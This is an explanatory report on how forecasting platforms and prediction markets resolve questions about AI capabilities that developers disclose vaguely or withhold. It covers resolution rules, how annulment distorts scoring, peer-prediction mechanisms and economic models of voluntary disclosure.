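# Resolving forecasts about AI capabilities that developers report vaguely or not at all

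## What it takes to resolve a question about an AI capability

Forecasters answer questions about future events with probabilities. After a deadline, someone resolves each question, and the forecasters learn how well they did. Many of these questions are now about artificial intelligence, such as when a system will pass a given exam, solve a class of mathematical problems or do a programmer's job. Anyone can look up an election result, but the company that built an AI system often has the only evidence of what it can do, and it decides what to publish, when and in what words. A forecast may therefore depend on both what the system can do and what its developer will disclose.

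### Criteria, sources and resolvers

Every well-made question has resolution criteria, the written rules that determine which outcome counts as correct. The forecasting website Metaculus compares them to a legal contract, because anyone who makes a forecast accepts the site's scoring method. The criteria usually name a deadline and a resolution source, which is the publication or organization relied on to determine the outcome. A resolver (a person, a panel, a vote or a program) then applies the criteria. On Metaculus, only administrators may do this.

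A yes-or-no question can also close without an answer. Metaculus marks it "ambiguous" when the facts remain unclear, for instance because the available sources don't cover the point. It marks a question "annulled" when the facts are clear but the wording does not fit them, or when an assumption behind the question turns out to be false. Forecasters get no score in either case, and this report calls both outcomes annulment.

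Silence from a developer can thus void a question on Metaculus. On other sites, the criteria often include a default rule, which sets the outcome if there isn't enough evidence. The data site Orrery reproduces one from a contract on whether OpenAI will announce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as a person. The contract resolves to yes if the company or an official representative announces it by December 31, 2026, and to no otherwise.

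That contract trades on a prediction market, which differs from a forecasting platform. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, asks people for probabilities, combines them into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and scores each person over time. Money plays a small part there. The human entrants in one seasonal Metaculus Cup shared $5,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. On Polymarket, a prediction market, participants buy tokens that pay $1 if an outcome occurs and nothing if it does not, so a price of 19 cents implies a probability of about 19%. Anyone may propose a resolution by posting a bond, typically $750, and others have two hours to dispute it by posting a bond of the same size. If a second proposal is also disputed, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on the answer. The exchange Kalshi resolves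 its contracts itself, applying each contract's terms to information from the source it names, according to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*. Another market, Manifold, uses play money, according to The Information.

When forecasts carry real money, people inside AI companies have a reason to trade on what the public does not know. Kalshi bars employees of a contract's source, and anyone with material non-public information, from trading in that contract. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* cites a Wired report that OpenAI dismissed an employee who had allegedly bet using confidential company information. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* describes four accounts that together made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a model by December 13, 2025. GPT-5.2 came out on December 11. The trades are suspicious but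 don't prove insider trading, since lucky guessers could have made the same ones.

### One test result, three questions

Suppose that a developer has an internal model, one that it uses or tests but has not released. On December 10 the model passes a demanding engineering test. The company says so on March 5 and gives the date of the test. Customers can use the model from June 2. Three forecasting questions about this episode sound almost alike:

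- A capability question is about whether an AI system can do something, whoever knows of it.
- A report question is about whether someone publicly states or documents that an AI system can do it.
- An access question is about whether the public can use a system with the capability.

If no other system passes the test in these months, the correct answers are as follows.

| Question | Deadline December 31 | Deadline March 31 | Deadline June 30 |
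|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: can any AI system pass the test? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report: has anyone publicly stated that a system passed? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Access: can the public use a system that passes? | No | No | Yes |

The capability row gives the correct answer, but nobody outside the company could have known it on January 1. A resolver deciding that day would have entered a wrong "no" or annulled the question. A resolver who waited until March would have got it right, but only because the company said when it ran the test. A capability question therefore needs two dates, one for the event and a later one after which the resolver stops looking for evidence. Resolvers may not be able to correct a wrong answer later, because Metaculus re-resolves questions when the first answer was wrong "given the information available at the time", and a secret test result was not available.

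Exchanges tend to avoid the difficulty by writing report and access questions. Kalshi's *EVENTCONFIRMED* is a template for contracts on any factual claim. These contracts pay out if at least one of 16 listed news organisations reports the claim as confirmed between the contract's issue and its deadline. Articles that say "allegedly" do not count, nor do those that cite only anonymous sources without corroborating evidence, but the template also accepts an article stating that "sources confirm" the claim. News of an internal model may well come from unnamed employees, so the resolver still has some discretion, even with so many listed outlets. Kalshi's *MODELRELEASE* is a template for an access question, and its source is the AI developer. Customers can check whether a model is on offer, so relying on the developer is less of a concern.

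A question that appears to be about an event can also turn out to depend on what a named source says about it. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) describes a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The launch took place, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it on national security grounds. The contract resolved to no, and traders who had correctly predicted the launch lost. Metaculus concedes that it is often unclear whether a question is about what an organisation says or only uses the organisation's statements as evidence of what happened. A question writer can remove the doubt by stating that only the named source's publications count.

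### What a developer may publish

Full disclosure means the developer publishes the result, the version of the system and the test conditions in enough detail for an outsider to check. The obvious motive is publicity, but a verifiable claim also persuades customers and researchers. OpenAI came close to full disclosure before it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It announced that an internal version of Astra had produced new results on ten sets of open problems and had formalised each argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, in the newsletter thezvi, reprints the announcement. As in the invented case, the model had the capability, and the developer reported it, before outsiders had access.

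The same episode involves selective disclosure, in which a developer publishes some results, usually the favourable ones, and leaves out others. Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote that the company had tried other major problems without success, but he did not list them. OpenAI's published results are enough to settle whether an AI system has solved a particular problem, but not what share of major open problems it solves, because they leave out the failures. A company has a clear commercial reason to disclose selectively, and can do so without saying anything false.

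A disclosure is vague when the published statement is compatible with both a yes and a no under the question's criteria. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was not unreasonable to believe that the AGI era had begun, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era." Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads this as a historical claim and points out that OpenAI did not officially declare that it had built AGI. For a contract that requires an announcement that OpenAI "has created" AGI, Brockman is the right sort of speaker, but he did not say that OpenAI had created it. Such wording can attract headlines without committing the company to a claim that critics could test.

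A developer may also publish a document and redact the part that matters. It can justify this on security grounds, because details of a model's skill at breaking into computers would help people who want to misuse it, or on commercial grounds, if the details would help a rival. Outsiders can't tell from the redaction which motive was behind it. A developer may also disclose a result late because it wants the news to coincide with a product launch, is waiting for experts to check the result, or prefers that competitors not know yet.

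Finally, the developer may publish nothing. It may be withholding a strong result to avoid scrutiny from regulators or a weak one to avoid embarrassment, or it may never have run the test. A resolver cannot tell from the silence whether a result exists.

### The clause in Metaculus's question on weakly general AI

One of the best-known AI questions shows how these distinctions mix within a few lines of text. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, put it to Metaculus forecasters, and about 1,800 people have since answered. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* is the same question under an earlier title, with four requirements for a single unified system:

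- It must reliably pass a Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
- It must score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to.
- It must reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance test, working from images of the pages.
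- It must learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

These criteria all concern capability. The resolution clause accepts either a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement by its developers" that an existing system is able to satisfy them. A developer's statement is a very easy way to resolve the question. The system has to exist, but it can be an internal model that nobody outside the developer can access, and the words "able to satisfy" do not clearly require that it has taken the four tests. The clause doesn't define what makes a statement credible or how confident a developer must sound.

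If people disagree about whether a given system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing decide by majority. The vote only settles disputes about systems that somebody has already pointed to, so it cannot produce a yes for a model the public has never heard of. It also fits poorly with Metaculus' current *Question writing and submission guidelines*, which tell authors not to give themselves or other community members authority over a resolution. For especially important questions, however, the site can appoint what it calls a Resolution Council. Gil notes a drawback of any such arrangement: when an arbiter's decision is hard to predict, forecasters have to forecast that decision.

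The question resolves to the first day on which someone publicly describes the system "and its capabilities" in a talk, press release, paper or other report. If the invented case used these four requirements instead of the engineering test, the answer would be March 5, not December 10. The resolution date may be earlier than the judgement that the system qualifies. If a company described a model in January and outsiders showed in August that it met all four requirements, the question seems to resolve to the January date, provided that the January description covered the relevant capabilities. It is unclear how much the description had to cover.

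The Metaculus question is best classed as a report question that contains a capability test, because its title says "publicly announced", and an earlier version said "publicly known of". A 2026 listing showed the question still open, with a median forecast of September 3, 2027. No demonstration or statement had yet led Metaculus to resolve it. An existing system might still have been able to pass, because developers have little commercial reason to prove that their models can explore every room of a 1980s video game.

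### Questions that fail and questions that nobody asks

Question writers had sorted such troubles before the present generation of models. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists six ways in which a technical question can miss the uncertainty its author cares about. Applied to AI capabilities, they look like this:

- Ambiguity: a term such as "AGI" has many meanings.
- Underspecification: the criteria leave out a possible case, such as a developer that stays silent.
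- Spurious resolution: an event fits the wording and misses the point, as when a model passes a test whose answers it has memorised.
- Trivial pathways: the outcome hangs on an unrelated cause, such as whether anyone bothers to run the test.
- Failed parameter tuning: the author sets a threshold so high or so low that hardly any doubt remains.
- Non-incentive-compatible questions: a forecaster scores best by stating something other than an honest belief.

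Trivial pathways distort forecasts most where developers control the evidence, because a forecast that seems to track technical progress may mostly track what developers choose to publicize. The incentive problem also arises with questions that can realistically end only in yes or annulment, which Metaculus warns against. "Does this company have a secret model that can do X?" is close to that pattern, since a leak could confirm such a model but almost nothing could rule it out.

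Some question writers leave such questions out. Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* invited suggestions for testing *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, but excluded any that were "impossible to resolve accurately". Its example was whether OpenAI has a secret model, like the scenario's Agent-1, that helps with its AI research. It also left out capital spending and power use, pending evidence that anyone could measure them for private companies. Leaving out questions that can't be resolved accurately is sound practice. The question about a secret model would pass a popular check, which Metaculus credits to Philip Tetlock, of whether a genuine clairvoyant could answer it. But Metaculus's administrators would find it very hard to resolve, and they normally reject questions that would take them more than about 15 minutes.

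The market included the scenario's predictions about revenue, the public mood, computer science skills, nationalisation in China and the computing power behind a public model, so a reader who used it to judge the scenario would mostly be judging the parts that outsiders can see. People who want to know whether AI is already speeding up research inside a laboratory get no forecast from it, and people with good indirect evidence cannot use it to build a track record on that question. The underlying limit, which Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes in a discussion of cause and effect, is that prediction markets can handle only observable events that allow somebody to pay the winners.

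Gil suggests a partial remedy: asking several well-specified questions about proxies for the thing that matters. One could ask whether OpenAI will state by the end of 2027 that an unreleased model did a given share of its research in 2026. The answer would still depend on what the company reports, and a company can keep it at no by saying nothing.

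## How the reporting rule changes what a forecast means

Three probabilities separate a forecaster's belief about the AI from her belief about the company. Let p be the chance that an AI system reaches the capability by the deadline. Let r be the chance that a qualifying report appears if a system does reach it, and f the chance that such a report appears if no system does. A report qualifies if the resolver would accept it as grounds for resolving the question as yes.

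The value of r can be low without any secrecy. Suppose the developer of a capable system has a 90% chance of running the relevant test, then a 70% chance of publishing the result in time, then an 80% chance of wording it clearly enough for the resolver. Multiplying these gives an r of about 0.5. The value of f is usually small but not zero, since a company may overstate a result or a resolver may read too much into a vague one.

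### What a scoring rule rewards

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, give the standard definition that a rule is proper if forecasters cannot expect a better score by stating a probability other than the one they believe. The rule is strictly proper if they would expect a worse score for stating any other probability. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is better.

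A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for stating their true probability that the question will resolve yes, even if they give the capability itself a different probability. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the capability exists but only a 30% chance of a yes resolution. If she states 0.30, her expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If she states 0.60, it is 0.3 × 0.16 + 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.30, which is worse. On a prediction market, she would likewise value a yes token at 30 cents rather than 60.

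### When silence counts as no

Under a default rule of "no unless reported", the kind used in the contract on an OpenAI announcement of AGI, there are two routes to a yes. Either a system reaches the capability and a qualifying report appears, or no system does and a mistaken report gets through. The best forecast adds the two:

forecast = pr + (1 − p)f

With p = 0.6, r = 0.5 and f = 0, the forecast is 0.30. Raising f to 0.05 adds 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, so the forecast becomes 0.32.

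A reader who wants the belief about the capability has to run the formula backwards:

p = (forecast − f) / (r − f)

This works only if the reader knows which values of r and f the forecaster assumed, and forecasters seldom state them. The table shows what a reader would infer from a published forecast of 0.30 if f is zero.

| Reader's guess for r | Inferred p |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | 0.75 |
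| 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 1.00 | 0.30 |

If the forecast is 0.30, guesses for r between 0.4 and 0.75 are all defensible for a typical AI company, and they give values of p from 0.75 down to 0.4. A guess below 0.30 must be wrong, because it gives a probability above 1. The problem is worst for secretive developers, because when r is low, a small error in the guess changes p a lot. If the true r is 0.1, a reader who guesses 0.2 halves the inferred p. If false reports are negligible, the reader can safely conclude only that p is at least as high as the forecast, because r cannot exceed 1.

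Changes in a forecast over time are just as hard to interpret. A rise from 0.30 to 0.45 could mean that p went from 0.6 to 0.9 while r stayed at 0.5. It could also mean that p stayed at 0.6 while r went from 0.5 to 0.75, perhaps because the company promised to publish its test results. A newspaper that reported the rise as faster technical progress would be right only in the first case.

Asking forecasters to state p and r separately helps readers, but scoring cannot enforce the separation. When f is zero, the score depends only on the product of p and r, so a forecaster who writes p = 0.6 and r = 0.5 gets the same score as one who writes p = 0.5 and r = 0.6.

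### When silence annuls the question

Other questions close without an answer unless somebody publishes a result either way. Analyzing this rule requires one more quantity, s, the chance that somebody publishes a negative result if no system reaches the capability. For simplicity, we assume that published results are always correct.

Since annulled questions go unscored, a forecaster can ignore every case that ends in annulment. What remains is a yes with probability pr and a no with probability (1 − p)s. Her best forecast is the share of yes among the two:

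forecast = pr / (pr + (1 − p)s)

Suppose a forecaster believes a system has a 60% chance of success, and developers publish half of their successes and a tenth of their failures. If unreported results resolve as No, the forecaster should state 30%. If unreported results annul the question, the forecaster should state 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.04), or 88%. For the same reason, the price in a market that refunded all stakes on annulment would move to 88 cents.

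Her odds on the capability are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. The annulment rule multiplies them by r/s, which is 5 here, giving odds of 7.5, or a probability of 0.88. Even a forecaster who gives the capability only a 20% chance should state 56%. If s is zero, so that failures never become public, every forecaster who gives the capability any chance should state 100%. This arithmetic is behind Metaculus's warning against questions that can end only in yes or annulment.

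If r and s are equal, the distortion disappears and the forecast is 0.6 again. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), a review, covers the general point that a proper scoring rule stays proper when the forecaster has only a fixed chance of being scored. Annulment distorts forecasts only when publication depends on the result, as it normally does when a company prefers good news.

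Economists know the same problem from conditional markets, which pay out only if some condition holds. Srinivasan and colleagues give the example of a market on death rates if a government adopts a health measure. The market may predict more deaths with the measure than without it, even if the measure works, because governments adopt such measures when many people are dying. An annulment rule likewise makes a capability question conditional on somebody publishing a result.

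### What to believe after silence

Once the deadline has passed without a report, a resolver applying the first rule enters a no. A reader who cares about the capability should not move all the way to no. By Bayes' rule, the updated belief is

p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

With the usual numbers and f = 0, this is 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. Silence lowers the probability that the capability exists from 0.6 to 0.43, so it would exist for 43% of similar questions that resolved to no. In those cases, anyone who cited the resolution as evidence that AI cannot yet do the task would be wrong.

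How far silence should lower a forecast depends on how often the developer reports its successes. If a company reports 90% of such successes, silence lowers a probability of 0.6 to 0.13. If it reports 10%, the probability falls only to 0.57. Silence is also weak evidence against failure if the company sometimes announces failures. For a company that reports half its successes, the probability falls to 0.43 if it never announces failures and to 0.45 if it announces a tenth of them. If a company reports successes and failures at the same rate, its silence provides no evidence either way.

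These figures are based on a fixed r, but in practice r varies with the strength of the result and the developer's motives for hiding it, which disclosure theory is meant to explain. It also depends on timing. Silence in the week after a training run ends should hardly change anyone's forecast, since few companies would have finished testing by then.

### Gaps in the calibration record

Forecasters earn trust through their records. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 60% of the questions to which she gave a 60% chance resolve yes. Annulled questions are not counted. Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, which is clearly true of a record full of annulled capability questions.

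Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% probability that systems will reach the capability on each of 1,000 questions, and they reach it in exactly 600 cases. The recorded outcomes still depend on what developers publish.

| Successes published | Failures published | Scored yes | Scored no | Annulled | Yes share of scored questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 300 | 200 | 500 | 60% |
| 50% | 10% | 300 | 40 | 660 | 88% |
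| 10% | 50% | 60 | 200 | 740 | 23% |

The forecaster's judgement is the same in all three rows. In the first, she loses half her data, but her record is still fair. In the second, she looks far too cautious. In the third, she looks far too confident, which could happen with a dangerous capability if developers prefer to announce that a model lacks it and keep quiet when a model has it.

The gaps can also reverse a ranking. On the 340 scored questions in the second row, a colleague who states 90% every time has an average Brier score of 0.10, better than her 0.18. If all 1,000 questions could be scored, he would get 0.33 and she would get 0.24. A platform that picked its best forecasters from the scored questions would therefore pick the wrong one. But if the question was about resolution, his 90% was close to the right answer and she had misread the rule.

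A researcher who knows only the scored results and the number of annulments can infer little about the full set. In the second row, 300 questions are known to be yes and 660 are open, so the true share of yes is between 30% and 96%. If a platform hides its annulled questions, the researcher can't calculate even that range. Resolving open questions as no by default removes the gaps but introduces errors. The same 1,000 questions would resolve as 300 yes and 700 no, and the forecaster would look overconfident.

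Random checking would be a better solution. Lehmann gives the example of a sponsor who wants honest beliefs about whether ten studies will replicate. The sponsor doesn't need to replicate all ten, because forecasters still do best by reporting what they believe as long as each forecast has some chance of being checked against a real result. For AI capabilities, someone would have to test a random sample of the systems in question, and the developers would have to give the testers access.

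### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Some economists propose scoring forecasters against one another when nobody will ever publish the answer. The simplest version pays people for giving the same answer, but it fails because it encourages them to report only what they expect others to know. Lehmann imagines two players who label a picture of a lynx. One recognises an Iberian lynx but expects her partner not to, so she does best by writing "lynx".

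Peer prediction is an attempt to fix this. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) consider raters who each receive a private signal about a product's quality and report it to a central office. The office uses each report to calculate a probability for the next rater's report, then scores that probability with a proper scoring rule against what the next rater says.

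Their example has two equally likely product types. A good product gives a rater a high signal 85% of the time, and a bad one does so 45% of the time. A rater who sees a low signal should still expect the next rater to see a high one, with probability 0.54, so paying her for agreement would tempt her to report "high". Under peer prediction with the logarithmic score, if she honestly reports "low", the office predicts a high report from the next rater with probability 0.54, and her expected score is −0.69. If she reports "high", the office predicts 0.71, which overstates the probability, and her expected score drops to −0.75. Reporting honestly is her best choice as long as the other raters do the same.

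For an unreleased model, the "product" is the model and the "signal" is whatever each forecaster has picked up about it. The office must know the forecasters' shared starting belief and how often each kind of signal occurs when the capability exists and when it does not. A film-rating site can estimate such numbers from its history, but nobody has a comparable history of secret models that later came to light.

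Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, does not need that knowledge. Respondents answer a question and predict how others will answer it. An answer scores the logarithm of its actual share divided by the share that people predicted on average, so it scores well if it is more common than people predicted. If 30% say yes and the average prediction was 20%, a yes scores ln(0.30/0.20), about 0.41, and a no scores ln(0.70/0.80), about −0.13. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the shares. Prelec's reasoning is that people who hold an opinion tend to think it more widespread than others do, so each respondent should expect her true answer to be more common than the average prediction. The original version needs a large group, answers in categories and a shared starting belief, although later variants work with two or three people.

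In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues recruit forecasters with strong records, split them into separate teams and pay each person according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to work hard and judge well, her best guess at their median is her best guess at the truth. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the method for long-range scenarios that are hard to score in the usual way.

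The self-resolving market of Srinivasan and colleagues puts the comparison inside a single market. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and state a probability. After each forecast the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone before them earns money for moving the forecast towards the final one. If the previous forecast was y, a forecaster's own is x and the final one is z, she earns

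z ln(x/y) + (1 − z) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y))

Someone who moves the forecast from 0.40 to 0.60 earns 0.16 if the final forecast is 0.70 and loses 0.08 if it is 0.40. The final forecaster has seen everything the others revealed, so her forecast stands in for the truth. The proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes that forecasters are rational and risk-neutral and start with the same belief. It also assumes that their signals are independent of one another given the truth, and that no signal is arbitrarily strong or arbitrarily uninformative.

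### Shared ignorance

All four methods reward some kind of agreement, and people can agree without knowing anything. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if they all give the same number. They can agree on zero without any work, on 100 million after a quick search, or on 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, none of them gains by changing their answer alone. The proposed remedy is to include at least one person whom everyone knows to be diligent. The others must then match her answer to win, which works only if diligent work leads everyone to the same answer.

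Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers played a simple peer-prediction game many times and soon coordinated on false reports that paid better than the truth. A comparison group on flat pay reported more honestly. The game made coordination easy and honesty took no effort, so the result may not carry over to difficult forecasts. Theorists have also improved the payments. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) modifies the scheme so that honesty generally pays more than any other equilibrium. In a self-resolving market, forecasters who all repeat one number earn nothing.

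Better payments cannot help when honest forecasters have no information to report. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on economic research with language models, describes a failed attempt to use payments to reward honest grading. The statistic used for scoring was independent of what the grader had seen, so a grader could do at least as well by giving the same mark every time. Outsiders guessing about a secret model are in much the same position, because the evidence they see barely depends on the truth and so their forecasts just repeat what they already believed.

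In a self-resolving market, a forecaster's own belief can differ from what she expects the final forecaster to believe, which gives her a reason to misreport. Srinivasan and colleagues derive how many later forecasters, each with fresh information, are enough to keep that gap small. If a yes-or-no signal is right 70% of the time, their formula gives 45 forecasters for a gap of at most one percentage point. If it is right only 55% of the time, the formula gives 461. If the signal carries no information, no number is enough. These figures assume independent signals, but people who follow AI companies tend to read the same announcements and leaks, and forecasters who all rely on one rumour have only one signal between them.

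Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring by having 1,284 people forecast ten short-term quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, and later checking the answers. On a standardised error measure, where lower is better, the median was −0.52 under reciprocal scoring, −0.53 under Brier scoring and −0.34 with no reward for accuracy. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each forecast, Brier scoring did slightly better. However, as Lehmann points out, the participants under reciprocal scoring were trying to match a panel of proven forecasters who were themselves competing on real outcomes. They therefore had good reason to treat the panel as a proxy for the truth, and they were forecasting quantities with plenty of public data.

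A second study came closer to the hard case. In the summer of 2020, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how various policies would change American deaths from COVID-19, and their rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83. Yet the pooled median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. Close agreement on one part of the problem did not prevent a large shared error on another. No final count could have exposed such an error in the estimates of policy effects.

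### One insider

An insider can make an ordinary market more accurate, because her trades move the price towards the truth and she profits when the truth comes out. If it never comes out, she profits only to the extent that others come to know what she knows.

Suppose a self-resolving market stands at 0.30 and an employee of the developer knows that the model passed. She states 0.95. The other forecasters do not know who she is and treat her forecast as noise, and the market closes at 0.35. By the formula above, she loses 1.31. If she had stated 0.35, she would have made a tiny profit. In a market that later resolved to yes, the same move to 0.95 would have earned her 1.15 under the logarithmic rule.

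If the others do recognise her as an insider, she can move their forecasts to any value she chooses. A false forecast of 0.05 would earn her 0.20 if the market followed and closed there, whereas she would have lost 1.79 if the question had resolved to a verified yes. A truthful forecast would earn her even more, but an employee who wants the capability to stay hidden could mislead everyone and still profit. The formal guarantee does not cover this case because it requires that every signal be possible whether or not the capability exists, and an employee can see a model pass a test only if it passed.

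A lone insider does no better under the truth serum. If one person in a hundred says yes and the average prediction was that 5% would, her answer earns ln(0.01/0.05), or −1.61, while those who wrongly say no earn about 0.04. Peer prediction has a related weakness, which Miller and colleagues illustrate with Canice Prendergast's 1993 model of "Yes-Men". A subordinate knows something about a business decision and something about what the boss will think of it. No scoring formula can separate these two kinds of knowledge, so she partly reports what the boss wants to hear. An insider who knows both the test result and the prevailing opinion among forecasters faces the same temptation.

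Karger and colleagues anticipate the problem. They calculate that if each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9 to the power of 50, or 0.5%, so it makes sense to use the information. This reasoning works for an article in an obscure language. But if a result is behind a company's security and each person has perhaps a 0.1% chance of finding it, the other team misses it 95% of the time, and an insider does best to forecast as if she didn't know it. Some forecasters departed from honesty in smaller ways even without secrets. Of 19 who completed a survey after the COVID-19 study, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

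Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such mechanisms and does not yet recommend any of them for practical use, because the evidence is sparse and most are too complicated for participants to understand. Many apparent tests of the truth serum simply told people that honest answers would earn them more, which did make their answers more honest. In one experiment, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when nothing was at stake and 47% when told that truthful answers would earn more. People whose donations were real gave 44%. These respondents knew what they would do and needed only a reason to say so, whereas forecasters outside an AI company may not know what its model can do, even if they answer honestly.

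## Theory and experiments on reading silence and vague statements

A developer decides case by case whether to report a result, so others can learn from its silence only if they understand its reasons. Economists have studied such decisions since the early 1980s, mostly by imagining sellers who know the quality of their goods and buyers who do not. They call the party with the information the sender and the party who has to judge it the receiver. For AI capabilities, the sender is the developer and the receiver may be a forecaster, a resolver or a customer.

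### Why silence can reveal the worst

The best-known result in this field is called unraveling. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reach it by essentially the same argument.

Suppose that AI models come in five capability levels, all equally likely. Each company knows its model's level and wants outsiders to believe it is as high as possible. The company can stay silent or publish proof of the level at no cost, but it cannot lie. Outsiders know all this. When a company is silent, they estimate its model's level as the average of the levels at which a company would stay silent.

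1. If every company stayed silent, outsiders would estimate level 3. Companies at levels 4 and 5 would do better by publishing.
2. Once those companies publish, silence can come only from levels 1, 2 and 3, which average 2. A company at level 3 now does better by publishing.
3. That leaves levels 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so a company at level 2 publishes too.
4. Only level 1 is left, and outsiders who meet silence conclude that the level is 1.

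The receiver assumes that a sender withholds information only if it is very unfavourable, which is always true in this example. Milgrom calls this attitude "extreme skepticism".

Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to hear only a few of the facts a salesman could offer. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst fact he reported. If a company launches a model with scores on five of the 30 benchmarks it ran, a reader who follows this logic will assume that the other 25 scores are no more impressive than the weakest of the five.

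Milgrom notes that the argument requires the buyer to be able to verify each fact and also the statement "I have reported everything I know." Outsiders can sometimes check a published AI score, but they can hardly ever check that a company has no unpublished ones.

### Costs and missing results

Robert Verrecchia showed in a 1983 model that unraveling can stop early if publishing is a burden. The burden may be the expense of proving the claim, or the harm that regulators, customers or competitors can do once they know it. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) describes the model and its successors.

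In the five-level example, suppose that publishing hurts a company as much as losing 1.2 levels of reputation. If all companies start out silent, level 5 publishes because it nets 3.8, more than the 3 it would get by staying silent. The average for silence falls to 2.5, so level 4, which nets 2.8, publishes too. The average is now 2, and level 3 stays silent because it would net only 1.8. A silent company could then be anywhere from poor to middling. If outsiders had assumed from the start that only levels 1 and 2 stay silent, level 3 would have published, because silence would have earned it just 1.5. The amount of disclosure can therefore depend on what people expect, even when the harm from publishing is the same.

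A company may also be silent because it has nothing to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even information that competitors could not use. In his model, managers cannot prove that they lack information, so one with bad news can pass for one with no news. The table applies this model to the five levels, again assuming that disclosure is free. The first column shows the chance that the company has run the test.

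| Chance that the company has a result | Results it withholds | Outsiders' estimate after silence | Share of silent companies that have a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Level 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 90% | Level 1 | 1.7 | 64% |
| 50% | Levels 1 and 2 | 2.6 | 29% |
| 10% | Levels 1 and 2 | 2.9 | 4% |

*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) states that, for a given disclosure policy, silence is more likely to be concealment when the sender is more likely to have the information. Before a launch, a company will almost certainly have run the coding benchmarks that its rivals advertise, so a missing score suggests that the model did poorly. Developers have little reason to test models on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, so silence about it is almost no evidence of a poor result.

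Bertomeu and colleagues show that both explanations are cases of one model, in which each sender has a disclosure cost that outsiders can only guess. The model treats a company without a result as having an infinite cost. The researchers fitted it to managers' forecasts of their firms' earnings. Many of those forecasts were bad news, which managers would never publish if they all faced the same fixed cost. The estimated costs were high on average and varied widely. If AI companies' costs vary as much, a reader who doesn't know a particular company's costs cannot tell how bad a sign its silence is.

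*Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) discusses how unraveling can also fail because the receiver has only a few possible responses. Suppose a customer will buy a model if she expects at least level 3. If every company stays silent, she expects exactly 3 and buys. Companies at levels 3 to 5 then have no reason to publish, because they already make the sale, and companies at levels 1 and 2 would lose the sale by publishing. A resolver who can enter only yes or no is in a similar position. But if the default is no, a company that wants a yes has to produce evidence.

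### Strong results that developers hide

In all the examples so far, the company wants to look as capable as possible. AI companies usually do, but they sometimes have reason to hide their best result.

Suppose that level 5 includes the skill to break into well-defended computers, and that announcing it would bring a government inquiry that would harm the company more than any gain in reputation would help it. A company at level 5 then stays silent whatever outsiders think. Companies at levels 3 and 4 publish, while those at levels 1 and 2 stay silent because the average level of silent companies is now 2.67, which is higher than their own.

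Before the silence, an outsider would have given a 60% chance that the model was at level 3 or higher and a 20% chance that it was at level 5. After the silence, both chances are one in three, so the silence makes level 3 or higher less likely but level 5 more likely. A forecaster who practised extreme scepticism would put both chances at zero.

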